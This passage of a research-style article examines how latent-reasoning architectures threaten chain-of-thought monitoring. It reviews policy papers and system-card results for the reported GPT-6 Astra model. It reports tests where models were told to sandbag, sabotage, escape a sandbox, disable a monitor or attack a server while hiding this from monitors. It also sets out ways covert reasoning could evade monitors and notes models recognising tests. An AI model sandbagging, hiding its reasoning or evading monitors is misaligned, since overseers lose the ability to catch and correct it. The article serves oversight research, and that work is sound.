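| Latent reasoning that also improves written reasoning | 16 points | 8 points | 8 points | 0 |

This comparison avoids the problem with the unaided score described at the start of this section. The evaluator leaves the loops or continuous thoughts running, so any benefit from latent reasoning counts towards the unaided gain. The evaluator also judges larger models and looped models against the same trend, which takes Raschka's objection into account.

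Its weakness shows in the last row of the table, where latent and written reasoning improve together and the new design looks normal even though its unaided score has risen by eight points. If the two are complements, as *LoopCoder-v2* claims, many latent models could pass this way. Companies would therefore need to report the unaided score as well as the excess.

An overall index could also rise because a model knows more facts, even if it is no better at deceiving anyone. Redwood Research would ideally like the unaided measure to focus on the most worrying abilities, such as subverting oversight or communicating with other agents through hidden states. That would make the test more relevant, but a long historical series is harder to build for these abilities than for maths.

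### Thresholds for scheming precursors

Some safety arguments conclude that a model can't plan covertly because it has a low unaided score on a scheming precursor. A developer might require a model to score below 25% on the invented test of planning around a monitor. The ordinary model scores 20% and passes. The looped model passes with 10% when tested with one loop, but fails with 40% when tested with four. If the developer releases it with four loops, the one-loop result is no evidence of safety.

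The threshold should therefore apply to *b*, at the setting where the model does best. Fine-tuning matters more here than for an ordinary model, because a little training might teach the model to use loops that currently don't improve its performance. The model should also be retested if the number of loops later increases, even if the weights stay the same.

The usual test can miss latent reasoning altogether in some designs. In the Full-bandwidth Transformer, the hidden state returns to the first layer only when the model writes a token, so the feedback barely runs if the test allows only a one-word answer. In use, the model might write a 500-word essay about gardening while working on something else through 500 or more rounds of feedback. A looped model whose loops share a cache, as Dory's can, could do something similar. The standard unaided score would then be too low, the opposite of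 what the original argument predicts.

An evaluator could test for this by having the model write ordinary text on another subject before it answers. The filler experiments do something similar, but filler tokens give an ordinary transformer only parallel computation. In a model with latent feedback, each one could add another sequential step. No one has shown that existing models can carry out long plans in this way, and their training does little to encourage it. But a threshold has to cover what a model could learn to do as well as what it does now.

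Outsiders can't choose the right test without knowing the model's architecture. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) places architectures on a spectrum, from those that need a CoT for anything beyond a single forward pass to those designed to do without one. It suggests giving qualified third parties access to architectural specifications so they can check whether a model reasons by means other than a CoT and whether complex reasoning still requires one. A precursor threshold could require this check before anyone relies on a low score.

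If a model scores low under these stricter conditions, the case for its safety is about as strong as it was for an ordinary model, with the same doubts about elicitation and about whether the test resembles real sabotage. The developer of the hypothetical continuous-thought model, which scored 65%, can't use this argument and would need more direct evidence, such as the control tests proposed by Redwood Research. In these tests, a red team gets the model to attempt a harmful side task during its normal work, first with a simple prompt and later with fine-tuning, while a monitor tries to catch it. The result depends on whether the monitor catches the attempt, regardless of where the reasoning took place.

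## The 2025 call to preserve monitorability and the responses to it

Redwood Research's control tests can show whether a monitor still catches a latent-reasoning model after a company has built it. Korbak and colleagues wanted companies to consider monitoring earlier, while choosing an architecture. They published their position paper in July 2025, more than a year before the first reports of recurrent depth in a leading commercial model, and revised it in December 2025.

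The paper has 41 authors. Eleven listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, six listed OpenAI, five Anthropic and six the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Others came from independent groups such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which evaluates AI models. The authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Four more people endorsed the paper: Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Samuel Bowman of Anthropic.

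According to a note on the first page, the authors speak for themselves and not necessarily for their employers. So no company had promised anything, even though some of the signatories help decide what their companies build.

### Four ways to lose a readable chain of thought

Korbak and colleagues describe four developments that could make a CoT less useful to a monitor:

- **More reinforcement learning on outcomes.** Older training methods relied on text that people wrote or judged. Rewarding only right answers gives a model no reason to stay readable, and its language may drift as developers scale this training up.
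- **Training the CoT directly.** A developer might reward reasoning that is short, follows a certain style or contains nothing offensive. The text could then reflect the model's decisions less accurately.
- **Indirect pressure.** The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to look good can also change the reasoning. If developers use a monitor's findings to fix their training environments, they may gradually select for models that the monitor doesn't flag.
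- **New architectures.** A model that reasons in a continuous latent space might not need to put any of its thoughts into words.

The first three change what a model writes, while a new architecture can remove its need to write out its reasoning. A new architecture is also harder to reverse. If a CoT deteriorates during training, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, but a model designed around latent reasoning has no earlier version that reasons in text. In a talk titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak called a move to such architectures "probably most worrying".

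### What the paper asks for, and what it leaves out

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers create standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and consider the scores when deciding what to train and release.

The paper's request about architecture is mild. Developers "might consider whether to proceed" with a design whose reasoning a monitor couldn't read, and they would record that choice in the system card if they release such a model. The paper proposes no ban and no minimum score. A company could meet the request in full by considering the matter, going ahead and disclosing its decision, and it would not have to disclose the decision if it used the model only internally.

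Some of this caution is deliberate, because Korbak and colleagues warn that firm commitments to protect the CoT in its current form could block better safety methods. Their example is process supervision, which rewards a model for how it reasons as well as for its answer. They think it plausible, "though far from clear", that this could substantially improve a model's alignment. If it did so and made the model only slightly harder to monitor, a developer might reasonably choose to use it.

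That argument is about training on the CoT. The paper identifies no comparable safety benefit from latent reasoning, so the warning applies less strongly to a narrower commitment that covers only architecture.

Korbak and colleagues also decline to say whether companies should show the full CoT to users. Users could spot problems and report them, but a company that publishes its model's reasoning has a strong incentive to train that reasoning to look respectable.

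### Competition and the monitorability tax

Delaney, Guest and Araujo (2025), in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe keeping models monitorable as a coordination problem. Reasoning that isn't in human language might deliver similar performance at lower cost. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept monitorable designs, but each may fear losing to a rival that doesn't, so competition may push all of them towards latent reasoning.

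Delaney and colleagues argue that the right remedy depends on the "monitorability tax", meaning how much a developer loses by preserving monitorability compared with how much society benefits. An invented example shows why the size of this tax matters. Two developers can each keep readable reasoning or switch to latent reasoning. A developer that switches gains efficiency, but each switch lowers both developers' payoffs by 2 because safety is reduced.

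| Efficiency gain from switching | Both keep readable reasoning | Only one switches | Both switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 each | −1 for the switcher, −2 for the other | −3 each |
| 3 | 0 each | 1 for the switcher, −2 for the other | −1 each |
| 5 | 0 each | 3 for the switcher, −2 for the other | 1 each |

With a gain of 1, neither developer wants to switch, so they need no agreement. With a gain of 3, each does better by switching whatever the other does, so both switch and end up worse off than if neither had. An agreement not to switch would help them both, provided each can check that the other is keeping it. With a gain of 5, both developers prefer that they both switch. People outside the two companies may still lose, in which case a government has to intervene. If one of the companies is abroad, a single government may not be enough.

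Delaney and colleagues consider voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements, along with ways to verify compliance with each. However large the monitorability tax turns out to be, they recommend that developers publish monitorability evaluations, that governments prepare to verify future rules, and that outside researchers look for ways to oversee the next generation of architectures in case the effort to keep the current one fails.

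### Testing whether a monitor can tell what happened

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers released a suite of 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, described in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, so a monitorability score depends on both the model and the monitor.

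The suite contains three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the answer. In a process test, they use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of a few theorems, and check whether the monitor can identify which solution the model used. In an outcome-property test, they choose something they can verify in the output, such as cheating on a coding task, and check whether the monitor can predict it.

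A monitor that flagged every answer would catch all misbehaviour and be useless. OpenAI's charts therefore use a score called G-mean², which in its usual definition is

(share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of harmless cases it clears).

A monitor that flags everything scores 100% × 0% = 0. One that gets 80% of both kinds right scores 64%.

OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, reading the CoT worked much better than reading only actions and final outputs, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Monitorability was very low, and lowest overall, on a test of whether reasoning about pleasing the user was visible. To check the evaluations, Guan and colleagues deliberately put training pressure on the CoT, and the scores fell as expected.

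Two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, a better result than Korbak and colleagues might have expected. But these were only two runs, and OpenAI said that much larger ones could have a different effect.

#### A price for being easier to monitor

OpenAI's most relevant result for latent reasoning came from ordinary transformers. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations. To measure this effect, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, gave them the same kind of reasoning training, and compared them at equal capability.

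A small model reasoning at length could come close to the capability of a large model reasoning briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, it needed more computation to answer and was sometimes slightly less capable. OpenAI also calls this a monitorability tax, but uses the term only for the burden on the developer, without comparing it to any benefit to society. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend, so the exact size of the tax is uncertain.

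Developers can also recover some information by questioning a model after it has responded. When OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, monitoring improved, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly. Most of the improvement came from the models' new reasoning rather than from their answers to the questions. The method would presumably help less with a model that could work out its reply without writing out its reasoning.

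#### Legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a simpler approach in which another language model reads the CoT and grades its legibility and coverage. Legibility is how easily the person who wrote the prompt could follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the CoT contains all the reasoning the original model needed to reach its output.

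The grader scores legibility and coverage separately. If someone asks a question in English and the model reasons fully in French, the CoT can get zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. A CoT stating that the model guessed at a multiple-choice question also gets full marks for coverage, because there was no further reasoning to report.

Coverage is the more useful of the two for latent reasoning. A looped model that did half of a derivation in its hidden states would leave a gap in its written reasoning, however clear the rest was. But the grader has to notice the gap, which is harder if it could also do the missing step without writing it out. Neither property shows whether the model used the reasoning it wrote. In a comment on *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases*, its author objects that proposed monitorability metrics can't detect steganography, meaning reasoning hidden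 in ordinary-looking text.

OpenAI's tests and DeepMind's grader are more useful together than alone. The tests can detect influences that the CoT leaves out, but they require a controlled experiment or an output with a known property. The grader can score any CoT, including one from everyday use.

### What companies now put in system cards

In March 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first to report how much better a monitor performs when it can read the CoT, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The card also reported CoT controllability, which is how well a model can change its written reasoning on request, for example by avoiding a particular word. A low score suggests that the model would struggle to disguise its reasoning.

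The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.3% at following instructions about its reasoning when its chains of thought were 10,000 characters long. In an accompanying study of more than 13 models, most scored below 10%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 36.1%. The same models followed instructions about their final answers in 38–69% of cases.

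Later reports were less reassuring. *Transparency Disclosures* notes that Anthropic found slightly higher controllability in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview, while OpenAI reported a substantial rise for GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind found no increase for Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for CoT length. However, it described Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible.

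OpenAI's outlook also changed within a year. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) tracks unaided capability and CoT controllability. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improve unaided reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase controllability. Pachocki et al. call both measures imperfect proxies but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they scale.

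Their result on reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which training on verifiable answers cut controllability more than tenfold. The effect may depend on the type or amount of training. Either way, a reassuring score for one model may not hold for its successor.

#### Reports that are hard to compare

*Transparency Disclosures* audits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind against five kinds of information:

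- access to the raw CoT and the architecture for qualified outsiders
- how readable the CoT is
- whether it reflects the model's actual reasoning
- how often a monitor misses harmful behaviour
- how much the CoT adds to monitoring actions alone

All three companies report the last in full and the other four only in part. They also use different tests and definitions, so readers can't rank the models by their scores. The audit leaves the choice of test to each developer, partly to make the scores harder to game and partly to let methods improve. That is a reasonable tradeoff, but it preserves much of the inconsistency criticized in the audit.

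In a pilot assessment, participating companies have already let the outside evaluator METR examine internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Architectural information is more sensitive. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would "generally seek" to share such information with outside evaluators when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warned of a high risk of leaks.

### An industry norm and a government forecast

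In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published an issue brief on chain-of-thought monitorability. In it, the Forum repeats the call for evaluations, asks developers to treat monitorability as a key safety feature, and recommends against training the chain of thought to "look nice", other things being equal.

The Forum goes further than Korbak and colleagues on architecture by stating a preference. It asks developers, all else equal, to "prefer architectures that require CoTs for serial reasoning" until interpretability methods offer similar insight.

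If "all else equal" is taken literally, the norm would rule out almost nothing, since a developer considers latent reasoning only when it expects some advantage. The Forum does give one stricter example, in which a developer turns down a slight gain in capability because the change would make the CoT much less legible. But it doesn't say how large a gain would justify that loss, and it states that other considerations may override its recommendations.

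Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem for UK AISI that May in *Loss of Oversight*. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities, and identified more than 20 ways oversight could deteriorate. They conclude that current oversight depends on properties that are likely to erode unless developers intervene, and that newer methods are not ready to replace it.

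Taylor informally sums up present-day oversight as "Not great, not terrible". The experts disagreed about whether latent-reasoning architectures will become dominant. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that if they do, one of the strongest current sources of oversight will disappear.

*Loss of Oversight* also covers memory, which the 2025 paper hardly discusses. Current systems usually store notes and send messages to other systems as text. Future systems might store vectors instead, or keep updating their weights between sessions. A company could then keep a readable CoT in every session and still lose track of what its model carries from one session to the next.

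Taylor and colleagues recommend keeping both reasoning and memory in text where possible. They also want developers to state which properties their safety arguments rely on and forecast whether those properties will last, so the arguments don't "silently expire". UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that its tests of unreleased models indicated several of these properties were weakening.

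### Redwood's proposal for verified disclosure

Voluntary system cards usually cover models that a company releases. In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed extending reporting to every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. A company can abandon a design more easily at the prototype stage, and outsiders would learn about a change in architecture before it reached a product.

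The proposal has three parts. The first calls for verified information about how much latent reasoning and hidden communication between models a company's architectures allow, with opaque serial depth as the suggested measure. An outside evaluator might not need to see the designs, because it could interview employees, who would also have a confidential way to report false statements to it.

The second part is evidence about monitorability itself. Companies would publish their results about every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report publicly, leaving out trade secrets where appropriate.

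Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design is still monitorable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants to know how much companies invest in risky architectures, for example the rough share of research computing and the number of researchers.

Like Korbak and colleagues, Redwood doesn't propose a ban. A company could follow the proposal and still build a model with a depth of five million, but it would have to set out its criteria beforehand, which makes it harder to invent a justification once the model has turned out well.

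*Transparency Disclosures* describes a September 2026 essay by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, who both co-wrote the 2025 paper. They want developers to commit to preserving transparent architectures, or possibly regulation to require it. A developer that moved away from CoT would have to show that its new design didn't make monitoring worse. This is a much stronger demand than considering the effect on monitoring and documenting the decision.

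### Too fragile to build on?

Critics can accept everything Korbak and colleagues say about the fragility of CoT monitoring and still conclude that companies might do better to invest in another form of oversight, if larger models need less written reasoning and can control more of what they write. Watts and Sokol argue that oversight needs a signal that a model can't easily hide and that is cheap enough to monitor all the time, since a monitor that reads the CoT can add as much as 20% to the cost of running a model.

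Their alternative is to train separate parts of a model for separate abilities. Training would send text about virology mainly through one component and examples of deception mainly through another. A monitor would watch which components were active and flag unusual combinations, such as deception together with virology.

Watts and Sokol propose experiments but report no results. They acknowledge that abilities may leak into other components, and that a deception component might be active for innocent reasons, such as when the model checks whether the claims on a web page are true. A company would probably also have to build the separation in from the start. The proposal is not yet a substitute for reading the CoT.

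In a post announcing their paper, Korbak and colleagues describe CoT monitoring as a medium-term measure that may not work on a superintelligent system, even one that reasons in English. More years of readable reasoning would let researchers study capable models and practise other safety methods while the problem is easier.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a two-part safety argument that accounts for this fragility. The developer first shows that the model has no dangerous capabilities without its CoT, then shows that monitoring can detect any dangerous capabilities the CoT gives it. If a new model's unaided score is too high, the first part fails and the developer needs another argument.

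This answers the objection only if the developer measures unaided capability well, with any latent computation left running. The second part can fail too. Bürger and colleagues showed that a CoT can almost never mention certain influences on the model, even when the model needs the CoT to do the task. Still, a developer can test both parts, and both may hold for a model that does badly on a general monitorability metric. One example in the roadmap is a model that invents nonsense reasons for its answers. Monitoring could still work for that model if it had to reason readably before it could cause a catastrophe.

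### Whether efficiency is worth the loss

Another view is that latent reasoning is a better way to compute. Watts and Sokol report that many people expect it to become the dominant approach eventually, because human language is unlikely to be the most efficient medium for reasoning. Cheaper and more capable models would benefit users, who don't expect to read every step that other software takes.

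The strength of this view depends on how large the gains are, and the publicly reported gains are modest. In the better-controlled comparisons of latent feedback and looped layers, the saving in training compute ranged from nothing to 18%. For a hypothetical $1 billion training run, 18% would be $180 million. That is a lot of money, but it is not obviously enough to justify giving up one of the main ways to tell what a model is planning. Companies may have better unpublished results, and a saving of half or more would be much harder to refuse.

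In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that advances in capability must not make AI systems harder to scrutinise. Korbak and colleagues treat monitorability as one consideration to weigh against others. On either view, the developer's savings are the wrong measure, because the developer keeps them while other people share the risk. OpenAI's results also suggest that developers don't always have to choose between a capable model and a readable one, since they can sometimes gain monitorability by using more computation.

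### Whether restraint can survive competition

The hardest objection to answer is that voluntary restraint fails when it matters. None of the proposals from 2025 or January 2026 includes a penalty. *Transparency Disclosures* points out that OpenAI reported a decline in monitorability for Astra, attracted heavy criticism, and released the model anyway. It concludes that reputational damage may not be enough to preserve monitorability. Even people who had co-written the 2025 paper took opposite sides in the argument over Astra, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

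Supporters of disclosure reply that companies may be reluctant to accept the tax because they can't tell whether their competitors are accepting it. In the invented example with a gain of 3, both developers would keep readable reasoning if each could trust the other to do the same. Verified reports would provide some of that trust and would give governments a factual basis for rules if voluntary measures failed. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare for verification early.

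This reply works only while the tax is moderate. If the tax is so high that each company would rather switch even if all the others did too, better information about competitors won't stop them. Disclosure can still help regulators and the public respond, but only a binding rule would prevent the switch, and a rule in one country might move the work to another.

If companies avoided latent reasoning for a few years and then adopted it, they would have much more computing power to apply to it all at once. Capabilities might then jump just as the models' written reasoning stopped being informative. This risk makes the least prominent of Delaney and colleagues' recommendations more urgent, that researchers develop ways to oversee the next architectures before companies start relying on them.

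## GPT-6 Astra and the first reported use in a frontier model

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported, under the headline *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. Hashim points out that the claim came from one anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". Arike writes in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* that The Information likened the design to Huginn's and said OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

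### What OpenAI has confirmed

Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for details, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post. Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which amounts to confirming that Astra loops.

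Outsiders can't convert "within a factor of two" into a number of loops because OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth. Arike guesses three or four loops. The statement also doesn't compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol had half GPT-4's depth and Astra had double GPT-4's depth, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. As with any looped model, the figure means less if it leaves out paths through a shared cache.

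Some press coverage made the change sound larger than the evidence supports. Kahn writes that a looped model's final answer is its only output in natural language, but Astra writes a chain of thought, and OpenAI has published excerpts. He also cites studies in which looping cut computing needs by 50–90%, but the better-controlled comparisons of training compute found much smaller savings. TNW (2026) mentions reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed, that the company limited visibility into the model's outputs to improve its capabilities.

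OpenAI has made general commitments on monitoring. The *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls preserving CoT monitorability "a core goal of the research program". An earlier OpenAI post, "Path to Astra", which Arike quotes, promised additional CoT monitoring at release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that OpenAI "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour generalises, but the card doesn't specify the limit.

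### Monitoring Astra under ordinary conditions

The system card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the test suite from *Monitoring Monitorability*. The monitor, also GPT-5.6 Sol, judges what Astra did from the chain of thought alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything. OpenAI calls these conditions non-adversarial because it did not alter the signals the monitor received. The tests are still constructed, so they don't measure how often a monitor would miss something in everyday use.

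The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths when it read only the CoT, and significantly worse at most output lengths when it could see everything. It did better on Astra only when it saw just the actions and outputs.

Most of the decline comes from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they often omit the evidence the monitor needs. In three environments, including SHADE-Arena, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. But the equal-length comparison understates the practical loss, because people choose a level of reasoning effort rather than a number of tokens, and at medium effort Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment.

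The length of Astra's reasoning doesn't fully explain why it was harder to monitor. Even when it reasoned at length, it stayed harder to monitor on a test of destructive actions and on health questions involving a patient's opinion. The information OpenAI added shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its CoT looked independent of that information. Bürger and colleagues found the same pattern when a patient's sex influenced diagnoses by four open models.

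Part of the improvement from monitoring actions is real. On two tests, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. On others, Astra scored better because the monitor had misjudged Sol or because Astra hid a violation less skilfully.

UK AISI examined the raw text and found Astra's reasoning more compressed than Sol's, with more phrases of unclear meaning, though people can generally still follow it. Users see only summaries, and in UK AISI's tests up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. Outside monitors that depend on summaries could therefore have less information about Astra's reasoning than OpenAI does.

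OpenAI revised the card several times in September. By the 29th, its change log listed a corrected health benchmark, updated alignment tests and a rewritten section on models that reason about their graders, but no correction to the monitorability results.

### When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection

Other tests measured whether Astra could hide its reasoning if it tried. One measure is CoT controllability, which is how often a model follows instructions about how to reason. Among chains of thought of 750–1,250 tokens, Astra followed them in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. UK AISI, using its own test, measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, and found that control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

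These scores partly reflect unaided capability, because a model that doesn't need its CoT to answer a question can write anything in it. In one example, OpenAI asked which official was called the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about something else. Sol reasoned about the question anyway, while Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

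OpenAI also told the models to misbehave and keep a monitor from noticing. The table gives the results for Astra.

| Task | Monitor reading only the CoT | Monitor that also saw actions |
|---|---|---|
| Underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge | Caught under 11% (Sol: nearly 100%) | Caught close to 0% (Sol: the same) |
| Underperform on software tasks | Caught 0% | Caught 2.1% |
| Sabotage a replica of OpenAI's internal services | Missed far more than with Sol | Missed almost none |
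| Break out of a sandbox and disable a test monitor | Missed some, mainly at low reasoning effort | Missed none |
| Attack an off-limits server | Caught substantially fewer than when Astra knew of no monitor | Caught 100% |

Sabotage usually requires a suspicious-looking action, which a monitor can catch without reading the CoT. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, leaves only a wrong answer, which looks the same as a genuine failure. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". On the knowledge questions, however, the company's production monitor was equally unable to detect sandbagging by Sol. Reading Sol's reasoning had helped a specialised monitor detect it, and that benefit was lost with Astra.

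The production system was also weaker than the specialised monitor in the sabotage test. It sometimes failed to give Astra's actions the top priority level, the level that would have paged OpenAI's security team.

In the server test, OpenAI ordered Astra to attack, and a monitor that read only its chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI mentioned the monitor to Astra, without telling it to hide, the monitor caught substantially fewer. Of the results in the card, this comes closest to showing a spontaneous tendency to evade oversight, but OpenAI had to order the attack because Astra rarely attacks on its own. In the knowledge test, mentioning the monitor made little difference.

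#### Whether hard tasks still show

OpenAI asked Astra to solve a maths problem secretly while doing a software task. The problems were ones for which Astra normally needs 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. A monitor that saw everything always detected this. OpenAI infers that Astra can't conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk of evasion may be largely confined to harmful tasks that need no CoT.

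Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, disputes this inference in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026). He compares the model to a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read his notebook, so he can write down train times but not the plot. Similarly, a CoT can help with the innocent-looking parts of a plan while the incriminating part stays unwritten, a possibility that Korbak and colleagues had raised in 2025. Mowshowitz adds that the monitor was looking for a hidden maths problem, whereas a real overseer wouldn't know what to look for. The test is good evidence against one strong form of concealment, but it doesn't support a limit as broad as the one OpenAI draws.

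OpenAI justified the release by pointing to Astra's better behaviour. When it replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But the monitor relied on the models' chains of thought, and Mowshowitz argues that the fall in monitorability undermines such evidence. Tests that check actions avoid this problem. In one, the models could cheat by attacking an off-limits server, though they had not been told to attack it. Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. Even in tests like this, a model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

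### What Astra can do without writing

UK AISI put Astra's unaided maths horizon at 30.9 minutes and Sol's at 3.6 minutes. At the nine-month doubling time that Greenblatt estimated in 2025, that increase would take more than two years, but the two models came out within months of each other. UK AISI cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI also found a large increase in unaided ability, using a setting that prevents Astra from reasoning. OpenAI has no plans to offer this setting to the public.

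*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tests the model from the outside on 37 benchmarks, using a prompt that made it answer immediately, without producing reasoning tokens. It compares Astra with GPT-5.5, not Sol.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual patterns) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder patterns) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of links | 63% | 100% |
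| Strategic scheming, open-ended | 36% | 85% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Encoding a hidden message | 74% | 75% |

Astra followed chains of up to ten links without an error. In the different test by Detkov and colleagues, the open model Kimi failed most chains of six links. The scheming result matters most for oversight because it comes from a direct test of a precursor. But that test covers only 97 problems and allows longer answers, so Astra may have done some of its reasoning in the answer.

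Turning these scores into a time horizon is difficult because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. A curve fitted to the short-answer tests gives an estimate of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowers the estimate to about 19 minutes. Dropping the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved gives 9 minutes, which is probably an underestimate. The researchers estimate a range of 8 minutes to an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes, and acknowledge that relying on imaginary benchmarks is a serious weakness.

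The exact figure is doubtful, but the direction of the result is clear. The same researchers had earlier expected unaided horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that they would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Adding 500 counting tokens to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition maths by another 12 points, so the model can do better than it does when answering immediately.

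### Why Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI attributes the decline to greater general ability. Korbak, whom Mowshowitz quotes, blames "a jump in intelligence" and rules out both architecture and direct training pressure on the CoT. In the system card, OpenAI is confident only that architectural changes don't account for the rise in *controllability*. It doesn't say the same about unaided capability, and it reports that the two rose together. If looping raised unaided capability, it could have raised controllability indirectly, as the example of the masked man suggests.

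Pachocki's factor of two leaves room for this. Arike cites an estimate from research on open models that unaided horizons double whenever the number of layers grows by a factor of 1.3. On that estimate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by

2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6.2,

which would take Sol's 3.6 minutes to about 22. That would be most of the rise to 30.9 minutes. The calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because Arike has little confidence in the precise estimate and expects loops to help less than new layers. Astra may not be twice as deep as Sol either. But a doubling that sounds small in terms of architecture could still matter a great deal for oversight.

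Greater general ability surely explains part of the change, since unaided scores had been rising for years in ordinary models. Mowshowitz would have expected it to take Astra to between five and nine minutes. He calls the unexplained remainder "dark matter" and says that, as far as he knows, nobody predicted such a large decline in monitorability.

Training is the third possible explanation. OpenAI had previously found that controllability fell during reinforcement learning, but in Astra's case it rose. The company is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on the CoT. Mowshowitz suggests an indirect cause, which is that pretraining text now includes many accounts of AI companies reading their models' reasoning, and a model could learn from these to expect monitoring.

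GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model from the same generation, had a controllability score of 23.2%, only a little above GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.1%, and didn't become evasive in the server test. It was about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's cyber tests. These results fit the explanation from general ability, but they would fit the one from architecture just as well if GPT-6 Sol loops less than Astra or not at all.

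The experiments that could separate these causes require access to OpenAI's models and training methods.

| Suspected cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More recurrence | Train matched models with and without loops | At equal overall ability, the looped model has a higher unaided score |
| General ability | Compare Astra with an equally capable model without loops | Both are about equally hard to monitor |
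| Different training | Test versions saved throughout training | Controllability or unaided ability jumps at one stage, with the architecture unchanged |

Running Astra with fewer loops would take less compute, but the result would be hard to interpret unless OpenAI had trained the model to answer with fewer. The causes may also reinforce one another. Reinforcement learning might raise controllability only in a model that can already do without much of its CoT, in which case removing either cause would prevent the increase.

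### How much the architecture matters

Sebastian Raschka thinks the reaction to looping was overblown. He calls it "just a tiny architectural tweak" that doesn't suppress visible reasoning, and suspects that The Information either misunderstood the method or meant a different one. His main argument is that making a model larger has the same effect on written reasoning.

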